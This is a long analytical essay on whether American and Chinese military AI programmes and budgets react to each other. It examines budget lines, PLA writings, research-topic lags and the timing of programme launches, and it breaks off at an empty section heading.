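Congress decides most American defence spending every year by authorizing programmes and then appropriating money for them (Keys and McGarry, 2023, *FY2024 Defense Budget Request*). The president first sends Congress a request that divides the money into many lines, each with a code and an amount. Officials justify the spending in writing and sometimes mention China.

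Even these documents have gaps. For 2027 the administration wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". The only public explanation, in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), is that the money will speed up "disruptive capabilities". (The Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

China's government announces a single total for defence each March. It has occasionally divided the total into personnel, training and equipment, but it publishes no line for AI. If AI took up 1% of the budget and the PLA doubled its AI spending, the total would rise by 1%, or not at all if the money came from cuts to older weapons.

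### How much China spends on military AI

Estimates of Chinese military AI spending are rare and poorly explained. When the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024, Fox News quoted a cybersecurity executive who thought the request would bring the United States close to China's reported $1.6 billion. The article did not explain how the Chinese figure was calculated, so readers could not tell what it included.

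The contract awards that McFaul and colleagues collected give a rough minimum for the PLA's spending on AI. If the awards without a published value were about as large as the rest, they were worth about $730 million in total over twenty months, or $440 million a year. The PLA must spend more, because the collection leaves out classified contracts, most purchases by invitation and the work of the PLA's own laboratories.

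The public awards are an unknown share of all Chinese military AI spending, so any estimate of the total is a guess. If they were half, the total would be about $0.9 billion a year. If they were 5%, it would be $8.8 billion. The $1.6 billion figure would be right if they were a little over a quarter. With uncertainty this large, nobody could use such estimates to detect a Chinese reaction unless it was enormous.

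### The American figures and what they include

The US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 starts in October 2026. The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI for fiscal 2022 and gave no AI figure for fiscal 2023. The table shows the requests since then. CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its forces.

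| Fiscal year | AI | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion, plus $1.4 billion listed separately for CJADC2 | No separate category |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion, plus $1.4 billion listed separately for CJADC2 | No separate category |
| 2026 | No total in the budget overview's passage on AI | $13.4 billion |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion, including CJADC2 | $54.0 billion |

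The Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for fiscal 2025 was meant to cover AI systems, staff training and data management. But officials could not immediately list the programmes it included, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024).

The $58.5 billion comes from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) and is more than 32 times the 2025 figure. Much of the difference comes from what the 2027 figure includes. Adding CJADC2 to the 2025 request brings it to $3.2 billion, which makes the 2027 figure about 18 times as large. Data centres and other computing infrastructure, which the department plans to build over several years, account for $46.0 billion of the 2027 total. The remaining $12.5 billion is about four times the $3.2 billion for 2025. Even this comparison may exaggerate the growth, because $6.8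 billion of the remainder is for putting AI into weapons, other equipment and office systems, and the department may previously have counted some of that work elsewhere.

Autonomy first had its own category in the 2026 request. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion requested was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft. Some of these aircraft have a pilot on the ground and may use little AI.

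The $54.0 billion for 2027 includes $39.2 billion from a package called Drone Dominance. The whole package costs $53.6 billion because it also contains $14.4 billion for defences against drones. The two totals are nearly equal but cover different things, and adding them would count $39.2 billion twice. Only $4.5 billion of the package is specifically for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together, while $13.5 billion would go to a logistics network that includes leased sites and thousands of containers.

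Congress may also refuse to provide the money. The administration requested funding for the computing infrastructure and all of Drone Dominance in a $350 billion reconciliation bill, separate from the regular defence budget. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senators have put nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into their regular bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Much of the apparent surge in AI and drone spending may therefore never happen.

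### Old programmes with new labels

Spending on AI is hard to separate from spending on the systems that use it. In 2024 the Pentagon's comptroller, Mike McCord, said AI was "in so many places" that the official figure did not necessarily reflect its impact (C4ISRNET, 2024). Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* searched the 2025 request for keywords and found $20.9 billion in AI-related programmes, more than eleven times the official figure. That total may include the full cost of programmes in which AI plays a small part.

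Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told podcast host Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI took up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. That would be about $9 billion, between the official figure and Deltek's. Estimates vary this much even for a country that publishes its budget lines, so the $1.6 billion estimate for China deserves little confidence.

The definition of AI spending can change the direction of the trend. The official AI request doubled between fiscal 2022 and 2025, but Deltek's total for the 2025 request was $2.4 billion lower than its total for the enacted 2023 budget.

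Relabelling can make AI spending appear to surge when an army is buying the same things as before. Suppose an army spends $100 million every year on software that sorts surveillance images. At first it describes $10 million of this as AI. Two years later, after its leaders have made AI a priority, it describes $60 million as AI. Its reported AI spending has risen sixfold, although it has bought the same software throughout. If a Chinese announcement made the leaders keener on AI, the new label is a kind of reaction to China, but it has not improved the army's capabilities.

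A new name can also make a programme look younger than it is. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, a Biden administration programme, but someone who knew only the group's name might conclude that Washington started a drone programme after China's parade in September 2025. The Pentagon moved Replicator to Special Operations Command in late 2025 after it had struggled to deliver drones on schedule, which is a domestic reason for the change. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for it in 2027, according to DroneXL (2026). The 2027 request is probably mostly the Drone Dominance money under another heading, since Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bulk of it depends on reconciliation.

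Analysts can avoid some of these mistakes by following individual budget lines. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a procurement line for AI infrastructure that had no funding in 2025 or 2026. The line is new, but the department says the infrastructure will replace clusters of AI chips that it has been buying piecemeal, so earlier budgets must include the cost of those clusters under other lines.

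### The earliest budget that the parade could have influenced

The parade came too late to affect the fiscal 2026 request. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (July 2025) already included the $13.4 billion for autonomy. The next request, for fiscal 2027, came out in April 2026 and is the earliest that the parade could have influenced.

The parade may have had little influence even then. In a normal year, the armed services draft most of their plans by the summer, the defence secretary's office revises them in the autumn, and the president sends the request to Congress early the next year. On that timetable, the services had done most of their work on the 2027 request before the parade.

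But senior officials can make large changes late in the process. Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the 2026 budget soon after becoming defence secretary in January 2025. By July, the department had moved nearly $30 billion, about 3% of the total request, to programmes it considered more important. The parade could have led to a similar change in the autumn of 2025. The fiscal 2028 request will be the first that officials prepare entirely after the parade.

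Congress could have responded sooner, because it had not yet passed the regular defence bill for fiscal 2026 when the parade took place. Members could still have added money for drones, and any addition would show up as a difference between the request and the final law.

Money takes even longer to reach a factory. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but Senate appropriators did not release their bill until 19 November. Anduril was preparing to start production in Ohio in March 2026, a month before the 2027 request came out, so that request cannot have funded the early start. Anduril may still have hurried because it expected the money.

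The sharp rise in the 2027 request could be a reaction to the parade or to other events. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a major factor in the renewed worldwide interest in military AI. American forces also fought in 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says those operations exposed munitions shortages and slow purchasing of new technology.

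### Military spending and economic growth

China's military spending rose throughout the period from 1989 to 2018, but its economy grew faster, so the military's share of national output fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. The US share fell from 5.5% to 3.2%. In *A causality analysis. Military expenditures and economic growth in USA and China*, Gentilucci (2021) tested how closely each country's military spending followed its economy over these years. The data came from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, whose figures for China are estimates.

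Gentilucci used a version of the Granger test and found that output helped to predict military spending in both China and the United States, but military spending helped to predict output only in the United States. In forecasts of military spending eight years ahead, unexpected changes in output accounted for about 72% of the variation in forecast errors for China and 47% for the United States.

The contrast between the countries is less certain than it appears from these figures. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 45% to 99% for China and from 4% to 91% for the United States, so the true shares could be equal. The data are also limited. The Chinese test used six past values of each series, which left at most 24 years of data to estimate thirteen coefficients in each equation.

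Gentilucci concludes that Chinese military spending has been "only a response to economic growth". The result counts against the idea that China was devoting a growing share of its economy to an arms build-up. But it does not show that China was ignoring the United States, because the equations for each country do not include the other's spending.

Rivalry could also have affected the share of output that Chinese leaders chose to spend on the military. Suppose they always spend 2%, and output doubles from 100 to 200. Military spending then rises from 2 to 4, and economic growth predicts the increase perfectly. But if they would have spent only 1.5% without an American rival, a quarter of each year's spending is due to the rivalry.

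The part of American military spending that growth doesn't explain includes the effects of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and of political disputes over the budget, so it doesn't measure reaction to China. Gentilucci found a correlation of 0.6 between the shares of output that the two countries spend on their militaries, but both shares fell after the end of the Cold War, which affected both countries.

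A journal version, *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026), covers the same years, which came before most of the spending on military AI. A country can also keep its total military spending steady while moving money from tanks to AI.

### When officials cite China to justify spending

American officials sometimes mention China when they argue for more money. In March 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said the defence budget had to grow in later years, "especially in the face of rapid modernization" by China. The AI request that year was the same as the year before, because a deal between Congress and the White House had capped spending. But the Pentagon's total request for research and development fell from $145 billion to $143.2 billion, so officials might have cut the AI request too if they had been less worried about China.

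Officials mostly gave reasons other than China for the big 2027 requests. They justified Drone Dominance by "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and the computing infrastructure by the inefficiency of buying chips piecemeal, and neither public justification names China. An official quoted in *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* (Vincent, 2026) pointed to the White House's AI Action Plan. Presenting the drone request, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The budget overview does promise to "win the AI arms race", but that passage doesn't name an opponent.

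A mention of China in a budget justification is weak evidence that the programme is a reaction to China if officials would probably have included it anyway. Suppose they mention China in 95% of the justifications for programmes that respond to it, and in 70% of the justifications for other programmes. A mention would then raise the probability that a programme is a reaction from 50% to only 58%.

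With the same figures, a justification that didn't mention China would lower the belief to 14%. The 2027 justifications may be weaker evidence against a reaction than this suggests. The department says that more information on Drone Dominance is classified, and the classified information may discuss China. The administration also says it wants "a stable and fair relationship with China", which gives officials a reason to be tactful in public. If they left China out of 20% of the justifications for programmes that respond to it, rather than 5%, the belief would fall only to 40%.

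The Pentagon publishes one total for spending aimed at China's region, the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, for which it requested $11.7 billion in 2027. The total leaves out anything the military could easily move to another region, which probably includes most software and drones, so it cannot be used to work out how much American AI spending is due to China.

A better test would compare each request with the department's earlier plans. Its budgets usually include planned spending for the four years after the request. If an earlier budget forecast $3 billion for a drone programme in 2027 and the department then requests $5 billion, the extra $2 billion needs an explanation. If the amount matches the old plan and only the references to China are new, officials are probably using China to defend a programme they already wanted.

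To explain the extra $2 billion, a researcher would need dated drafts of the budget and the memos in which senior officials changed it. A memo that added the money and cited an intelligence report on Chinese drones would be strong evidence of a reaction. The case would be weaker if the armed service had asked for the same $2 billion a year earlier and been refused. Most of these records are secret, but Congress could ask to see them.

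## What do Chinese military writings show?

Chinese strategists and academics have published thousands of articles, reports and commentaries on AI in war, according to the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). Unlike tenders and budgets, these writings often explain why the PLA should want AI, and many discuss American programmes. But most of the writers do not decide what the PLA buys, so it matters who wrote a text and for whom.

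### Which writings carry the most authority

The table ranks the main kinds of writing from the most authoritative to the least.

| Source | Who stands behind it | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic guidelines, leaders' speeches and five-year plans | The Party leadership and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA | Short and vague |
| Defence white papers | The government | Partly meant for foreign readers |
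| Textbooks of the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University | The institutions that work out doctrine and educate officers | Years can pass between editions |
| PLA Daily | The PLA's official newspaper | Many articles give one writer's opinion |
| Journal articles | Individual officers, engineers and academics | The author may have no influence and no access to secrets |

According to RAND, an American research organization, the best indication of how the PLA would fight is the set of operational concepts it develops under the strategic guidelines. However, the most authoritative sources offer little detail on AI. Bresnick notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that definitions of the term remain deliberately vague. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) found that several texts from the Academy of Military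 Science mentioned intelligentization, but that the PLA did not seem to have an agreed theory of AI in war. Long discussions of American AI appear mostly in journals, whose writers have the least authority.

### The Third Offset Strategy and the rise of intelligentization

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy, which relied on learning systems, teams of people and machines, and autonomous weapons to regain an advantage over China and Russia. The first offset was nuclear weapons, and the second was stealth, precision weapons and the networks that connect them. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. Kania later wrote in a paper for the Hoover Institution that China's reaction to the strategy had shaped the PLA's priorities for innovation.

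Chinese analysts knew about the strategy. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, reports that they had published hundreds of papers on it. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, concluded that Chinese policy-makers were "clearly aware of and reacting to" it. But the articles Wood describes are mostly commentary. Two military professors pointed out that the strategy would need a lot of support in Washington because of its cost. Another professor dismissed it as Cold War thinking. Engineers from a state missile company, writing in an electronic warfare journal, thought its core was precision weapons that depended on electronic warfare. These articles are good evidence of awareness, but none records a PLA decision, and Wood recommended searching more authoritative texts.

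Chinese writers also disagreed about what the strategy was for. Some thought it was a trap to draw China and Russia into a competition that favoured the United States. Others thought it was a hoax to hide American weakness, and a third group thought it was a real attempt to stay ahead. Those who saw it as a trap had a reason to advise against a matching programme.

Fan, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the Academy of Military Science, predicted that China would not respond tit-for-tat. Fan expected China to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare, but did not list AI, even though Xi gave his speech only about nine months later. If the PLA had already decided to answer the strategy with AI, Fan either did not know or chose not to mention it. The US Army helped to fund the project that published the paper, and Fan may have wanted to reassure American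 readers.

The timing is consistent with a reaction. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military". Chinese writers showed little interest in the subject until 2015, and then interest grew quickly. But Xi had already called for military innovation in August 2014, before Hagel announced the US strategy, so the strategy cannot explain the general push for new technology. It could still explain why the PLA paid more attention to AI in particular.

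AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, is another possible cause. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania argues that this match, rather than a war, deeply informed the PLA's thinking about AI. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's technical principles and military potential.

Evidence of AlphaGo's influence also comes from higher in the military hierarchy. In 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission called for AI to support commanders' decisions, and cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of the technology's potential. This is close to an admission that AlphaGo, a commercial program rather than a Pentagon one, influenced its thinking. AlphaGo's influence also fits the PLA's focus on AI for command decisions, which Kania thought might be one of the features that set it apart from the American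 military. PLA writers who compared a Go player to a general had an obvious reason to think of command first.

However, AlphaGo's match against Lee cannot have started the discussion, because PLA Daily had published an article on the dawn of an "intelligentized" military revolution in January 2016, about six weeks earlier. Most plausibly, the Third Offset helped to interest Chinese officers in military AI, and AlphaGo then made the idea more urgent and drew their attention to using AI in command. Without the American strategy, the PLA would probably still have turned to AI after AlphaGo, though perhaps later.

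China's national AI plan of July 2017, which covers both military and civilian uses, is a better case of imitation. It came nine months after the White House published its own AI research plan, and analysts found close similarities between the two in both main objectives and detailed recommendations. But Beijing had already issued a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016, before the American plan, so the White House may have influenced the contents of the 2017 plan but did not give Beijing the idea of having one.

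The Third Offset was itself partly a reaction to China. According to Kania's Hoover paper, American leaders adopted it because China and Russia were building better military networks and weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. If Kania is right about both steps, Chinese missiles and networks led to American military AI, which then encouraged Chinese military AI.

### Multi-domain precision warfare

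The Pentagon's November 2022 report to Congress on China's armed forces described a new Chinese "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. Many English-language accounts present it as a response to JADC2 (now CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and weapons.

These accounts seem to go back to American officials. At the time of the report, an official said only that the PLA had "begun discussing" the concept, according to the U.S. Air Force's *China Military Power Report Examines Changes in Beijing's Strategy*. In January 2023, C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* cited American officials as saying that the need to counter JADC2 was driving the Chinese effort. Liu repeated this in the South China Morning Post the following week, crediting C4ISRNET. The trade publisher Shephard Media also presented the concept as a response to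 JADC2, in *China's multi-domain warfare concept could outpace US JADC2, warns ex-general*. The former general works for Cubic, which has its own multi-domain business.

The Pentagon's definition doesn't show whether the PLA adopted the concept in response to JADC2. Armada International's *MDO With Chinese Characteristics* (2023) quotes it from the following year's report. Under this definition, the PLA would use a command network with big data and AI to find weaknesses in the "US operational system", and then combine its forces to strike them. The definition describes a concept aimed at the American military but doesn't mention JADC2. Exovera's *The PLA’s Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) gives the Chinese name, *duoyu jingque zuozhan*, which means much the same as the English and doesn't explain why the PLA adopted the concept. The officials may have secret evidence for the link,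 but without a PLA text that gives JADC2 as the reason, outsiders can only rely on what the officials say.

The underlying idea is older than JADC2. *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* (Kim, 2026) traces it to the early 1990s, when PLA strategists began to see war as a contest between whole systems of connected forces. They were probably reacting to the United States even then, since the 1991 Gulf War had shown them what American precision weapons could do, but they were not reacting to AI. By October 2017 Xi was promoting "all-domain operations capability", and from 2019 the PLA was studying "multi-domain integrated joint operations", according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS, 2022).

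JADC2 could still have affected the concept's form or timing. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Report* summarizes an American study that dates the concept's adoption to 2021. Air University's *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (2020) describes how PLA newspapers had been assessing American ideas about all-domain operations since 2017, so Chinese planners had time to respond. To find out whether they did, a researcher could compare PLA texts from before and after JADC2. If the later texts added ways to attack the particular data links JADC2 depends on, the case that the concept was a countermeasure would be much stronger. If they contained only calls for better Chinese networks, they would be hard to distinguish from the plans of 2017.

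### What Chinese experts write about AI

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and examined 59 of them closely because they discussed obstacles to its use. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest were by authors from other organizations or with no listed affiliation.

Most of these experts thought that the United States was ahead. Authors from Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspects is an exaggeration. If the PLA's leaders also believe that China is behind, they have a motive to react. But Bresnick does not claim that these experts influence the PLA, and warns that censorship may have removed some views. Bresnick also chose the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so the sample probably makes Chinese experts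 seem more pessimistic than they are.

Many of the proposed remedies respond to China's own problems, and the PLA would need them whatever the Pentagon did. For example, experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper. Others worried that China had little combat data to train AI on because it had not fought a war for more than four decades. They recommended more simulation, help from commercial companies and methods that learn from small samples.

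Haver's study for Recorded Future covers PLA writing on generative AI. Hu Xiaofeng, who had written about AlphaGo in 2016, published an article on ChatGPT in PLA Daily in March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot's release. The next month, another article in the paper suggested that ChatGPT could help analysts search the internet in peacetime and combine battlefield reports in war. Both articles appeared before the Defense Innovation Unit's generative AI project reportedly began in May 2023, so that project cannot have started the PLA's interest. That interest seems to have followed a commercial product, as it did with AlphaGo.

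Some Chinese researchers were wary of ChatGPT-like technology. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that putting it into command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Researchers at a police university feared that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. They were in a sense reacting to American AI, but they were urging caution rather than calling for a rival weapon.

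### Domestic reasons for wanting AI

The same literature contains reasons for adopting AI that have little to do with American AI. One is that the PLA's earlier modernization produced more data than its staff could easily use. Kania found that PLA thinkers expected intelligentization to let machines process the data quickly enough to help commanders.

The PLA's doubts about its own commanders are another reason for its interest in AI. Kania's Hoover paper says that PLA strategists expect AI to make up for human shortcomings in decision-making. It also describes a reported project to give nuclear submarines an AI system that would reduce their captains' workload. Kania suggests elsewhere that virtual reality could appeal to the PLA because its officers lack combat experience and its training has not been realistic enough. A military that distrusts its officers' judgement might want such tools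 even if no other country had them.

These motives are only partly domestic, because how good the PLA's officers need to be depends on whom they might fight. Kania notes that the PLA measures itself mainly against the American military. But PLA officers could seem weak beside American officers even if the US military had no AI. The PLA would then be responding to American experience and training rather than to American AI.

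Some Chinese writers object to rushing into military AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The US Factor study found few such warnings in the 140 articles it examined, perhaps because people who write about military AI usually think it is valuable.

### Measuring who follows whom

Counting topics can show whether Chinese researchers follow American ones without relying on the reasons they give. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of research papers for 64 AI terms. The American data ran from 1962 to 2018 and the Chinese data from 1981 to 2018.

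For each country and year, they calculated each term's share of the total. They then measured the difference between two sets of shares:

Difference = ½ × the sum, over all terms, of |China's share − America's share|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The result ranges from 0 for identical interests to 1 for no overlap. Suppose that in 2005 China's papers were 50% on neural networks, 30% on decision trees and 20% on everything else. If the American shares were 45%, 30% and 25% in 1995, the difference from China in 2005 is 0.05. If the American shares were 20%, 40% and 40% in 2005, the difference is 0.30. China's interests in 2005 would then be much closer to American interests of ten years earlier than to American interests at the time.

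Ish and colleagues found a pattern like this in the real data. During the 2000s, China's choice of topics looked more like America's in the 1990s than like America's at the time, partly because Chinese researchers stayed with neural networks for longer. The gap closed after 2010. (Neural networks later became the basis of systems such as ChatGPT, so being behind the fashion was not necessarily a disadvantage.)

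They also measured how long China took to match American output on each topic. American researchers published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, and China first exceeded that number in 1993, a lag of six years. On average, the lag shrank by about 0.6 years each year and disappeared around 2011. China's total output grew by about 34% a year until it caught up with America's in 2008, and by about 7.5% a year afterwards.

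A lag is evidence of who came first, but not of rivalry, because Chinese researchers may have read American papers and found them useful, as scientists do everywhere. Ish and colleagues found no change in the data that clearly matched the start of a competition between the two countries.

The study offers little evidence about military work, because it does not separate military research from other research and cannot include secret projects. It also leaves out papers in Chinese. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 papers from China in the English-language database, while the equivalent search of a Chinese database found 10,733. The data end just one year after China's national AI plan.

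Researchers could apply the same method to PLA and US military journals, with Chinese civilian research as a comparison. If PLA authors moved towards the Pentagon's topics when Chinese civilian researchers did not, the PLA authors would probably be following the US military.

### When a mention of an American programme is evidence

The US Factor study found that 90 of the 140 articles it examined mentioned the United States, and that the word for the United States appeared more often than the names of all other countries combined. The study concludes that American success sped up China's AI plans. But if PLA authors mention the United States just as often when they write about tanks or field hospitals, the figure for AI is evidence only of a general habit of comparing China with America.

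An author may also mention an American programme to win an argument at home. In a 2017 article, Wang Li wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI. Wang worked for CETC, a state-owned company that sells electronics to the PLA, and may have been sincere, but CETC would benefit if officials agreed. A 2021 article in PLA Daily promoted AI for precision strikes by claiming that American forces had used big-data analysis to find Osama bin Laden in 2011. The author used the story to show that the technology worked, not to identify a threat that China had to meet.

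Such appeals don't always succeed. In 1988 Qian Xiaojiang pointed to rapid American progress in AI for military decisions and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency", but Chinese defence writers showed little interest in the subject for the next 27 years. If American progress was enough to set off a Chinese programme, it should have done so well before 2015. Something else had changed by then, such as the technology, the PLA's budget or the leadership's ambitions.

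One of the 140 articles refers to American programmes in detail but makes careless mistakes. It dates the Third Offset to 2016, two years late, and attributes the White House's AI research plan to the American military. Someone planning a response to the Third Offset would presumably have known when it began.

Changes between editions of a textbook would be stronger evidence. The National Defense University issued versions of its *Science of Military Strategy* in 2015, 2017 and 2020. If a new edition added a section on defeating a particular American AI system and left the surrounding chapters unchanged, its editors probably added the section because of that system. A change in one author's advice would also be useful. If an officer recommended more crewed aircraft before an American drone announcement and drones after it, the announcement may have influenced the officer, especially if the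 officer gave it as the reason.

It is also a good sign when a writer examines an American programme's failures or rejects part of it, because someone who only wants to use the American threat to win funding has little reason to do either.

### How American military writers use Chinese concepts

American military publications cite Chinese concepts too, mostly to describe a possible enemy. Warrior Maven's *Army Identifies China's Emerging Precision Attack Strategy* reports that the intelligence staff of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) has written about multi-domain precision warfare and the PLA's move from "informatized" to "intelligentized" command systems. Chinese authors, by contrast, often treat American programmes as models to copy as well as threats.

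The Army's concept for multi-domain operations, set out in a TRADOC pamphlet, comes closer to stating a cause. The Army begins the foreword by observing that America's adversaries have closely studied its recent wars, then says that AI and other new technologies are changing warfare. It gives both rivalry and technology as reasons for a new way of fighting, but presents AI as a general trend rather than something China started.

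Americans also cite China's military AI to win arguments at home. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, has urged the US military to talk more openly about the PLA's intelligentization. It complains that the military kept quiet about earlier Chinese projects and so lost time "for mobilizing a response". Wang made much the same case to Chinese readers about the Third Offset.

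## What does the timing of programme launches show?

A military programme has at least four dates: when officials decide to start it, when it is funded, when the government announces it, and when troops receive a usable system. A claim that one programme is a reaction to another depends on the decision date, but most chronologies use the dates of announcements and parades because governments publish those.

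Dating a drone flight by its announcement can reverse the apparent order of events. In October 2016, three American fighter jets released a swarm of 103 small drones. The next month, a Chinese company flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai, as The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* recounts. The Pentagon did not announce the American flight until January 2017, so it could look like an answer to the Chinese display.

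Drone wingmen are even harder to put in order. The Valkyrie, an American experimental drone meant to accompany fighters, first flew in 2019. In September 2021 the Chinese state company CASC showed a model of its FH-97. Kirton's *China unveils 'loyal wingman' armed drone concept* described the two as nearly identical in appearance. The US Air Force announced its wingman programme early in 2022, and China paraded several wingmen in September 2025. Comparing the Valkyrie's first flight with the FH-97 model puts America two years ahead. Comparing the model with the Air Force's announcement puts China a few months ahead, and comparing that announcement with the parade puts America more than three years ahead. Chinese officials have not published the date when they decided to build a wingman, so none of these comparisons uses it.

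China's September 2025 military parade is a poor guide to when the programmes it revealed began. *China accelerates air combat modernisation* (Kadidal, 2025) reports that the parade began a series of disclosures of aircraft programmes that outsiders had not known about. The PLA must have started these programmes well before the parade, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did so two years earlier or six.

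Congress may appropriate funds months before the Pentagon awards a contract. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon had awarded some contracts three to four months after Congress appropriated the funds, about 66% less than the usual time, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. That would make the usual delay roughly nine to twelve months.

### The main moves from 2014 to 2026

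The table gives the kind of date beside each event. A "display" is a public showing of a working weapon or only a model of one.

| Date | Country | Event | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | US | Defence secretary presents the Third Offset Strategy | Announcement |
| November 2016 | China | Company flies 67 drones together at Zhuhai | Display |
| April 2017 | US | Pentagon sets up Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI | Decision |
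| July 2017 | China | Government publishes its national AI plan | Announcement |
| March 2019 | US | Valkyrie drone flies | First flight |
| September 2021 | China | CASC shows the FH-97 | Display |
| Early 2022 | US | Air Force says it will pursue the Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Announcement |
| November 2022 | China | CASC shows the FH-97A | Display |
| August 2023 | US | Pentagon launches Replicator | Announcement |
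| March 2024 | China | PLA researchers describe ChatBIT, based on Meta's Llama | Publication |
| April 2024 | US | Air Force picks Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft | Contract |
| November 2024 | US | Meta opens Llama to American defence users | Announcement |
| November 2024 | China | State companies show an AI-controlled brigade and a drone that carries smaller drones | Display |
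| December 2024 | US | Pentagon creates a unit to speed up its use of generative AI | Decision |
| January 2025 | US | Anduril says it will build a factory in Ohio | Announcement |
| February 2025 | China | PLA and defence industry tenders begin to name DeepSeek | Purchase request |
| June and July 2025 | US | Pentagon signs with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Contract |
| September 2025 | China | PLA parades drone wingmen in Beijing | Display |
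| December 2025 | US | Pentagon gives its staff commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil | Fielding |
| January 2026 | US | Defence secretary orders all services to adopt AI | Decision |
| March 2026 | US | Anduril starts building Fury drones in Ohio | Production |
| June 2026 | US | Air Force orders at least 150 drone wingmen | Contract |

Five of the eight Chinese entries are displays. A display shows only that China had decided on a weapon by that date, not when it decided, so the table is more useful for testing whether Washington reacted to Beijing than the reverse. The table can still rule out some Chinese reactions. For example, CASC had a wingman concept by September 2021, so it cannot have taken the idea from the programme that the US Air Force announced the following year.

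China's FH-97A could be a response to the US Valkyrie, but their resemblance doesn't prove it. The War Zone's *China Is Cloning Kratos’ XQ-58A Valkyrie Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Concept* notes that Indian and Russian wingman drones look similar too. According to Air Recognition, the FH-97A's chief designer called the wingman a "key hot topic" in the drone field, which suggests that the company behind it was following a general trend.

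A newer drone at the 2025 parade closely resembles General Atomics' YFQ-42A, with a single air intake on top of the fuselage, according to Aita (2025), in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*. The YFQ-42A first flew a week before the parade, but the experimental drone it was based on had flown about eighteen months earlier, which gave Chinese engineers time to copy the shape. They may also have chosen the shape for their own reasons, since an intake on top is harder for ground radar to detect.

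The dates when systems were first displayed also need checking. Aita dates the FH-97A's debut to 2024, but Air Recognition covered it at the 2022 air show. The later date would make the FH-97A seem to follow Replicator, even though it came first.

Project Maven began as a response to a domestic problem. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped create it, told The New York Times that the military was collecting more footage and other data than anyone could make sense of. China's national AI plan came out three months after Maven's launch in 2017, too soon for Beijing to have drafted it in response. Maven has since changed a great deal. It now ranks targets and recommends weapons, so a Chinese programme from 2025 might be a quick response to those functions, even though counting from 2017 would suggest a delay of eight years.

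The Pentagon created its generative AI unit in December 2024, with about $100 million for early projects, a month before DeepSeek released its R1 model. It agreed to pay OpenAI up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI up to the same amount each in July. R1 may have affected the size or speed of these contracts, but it cannot explain why the Pentagon wanted to try the technology. By the time GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, there were several possible causes, including R1, the parade and better American chatbots.

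### The Beijing parade and the Ohio factory

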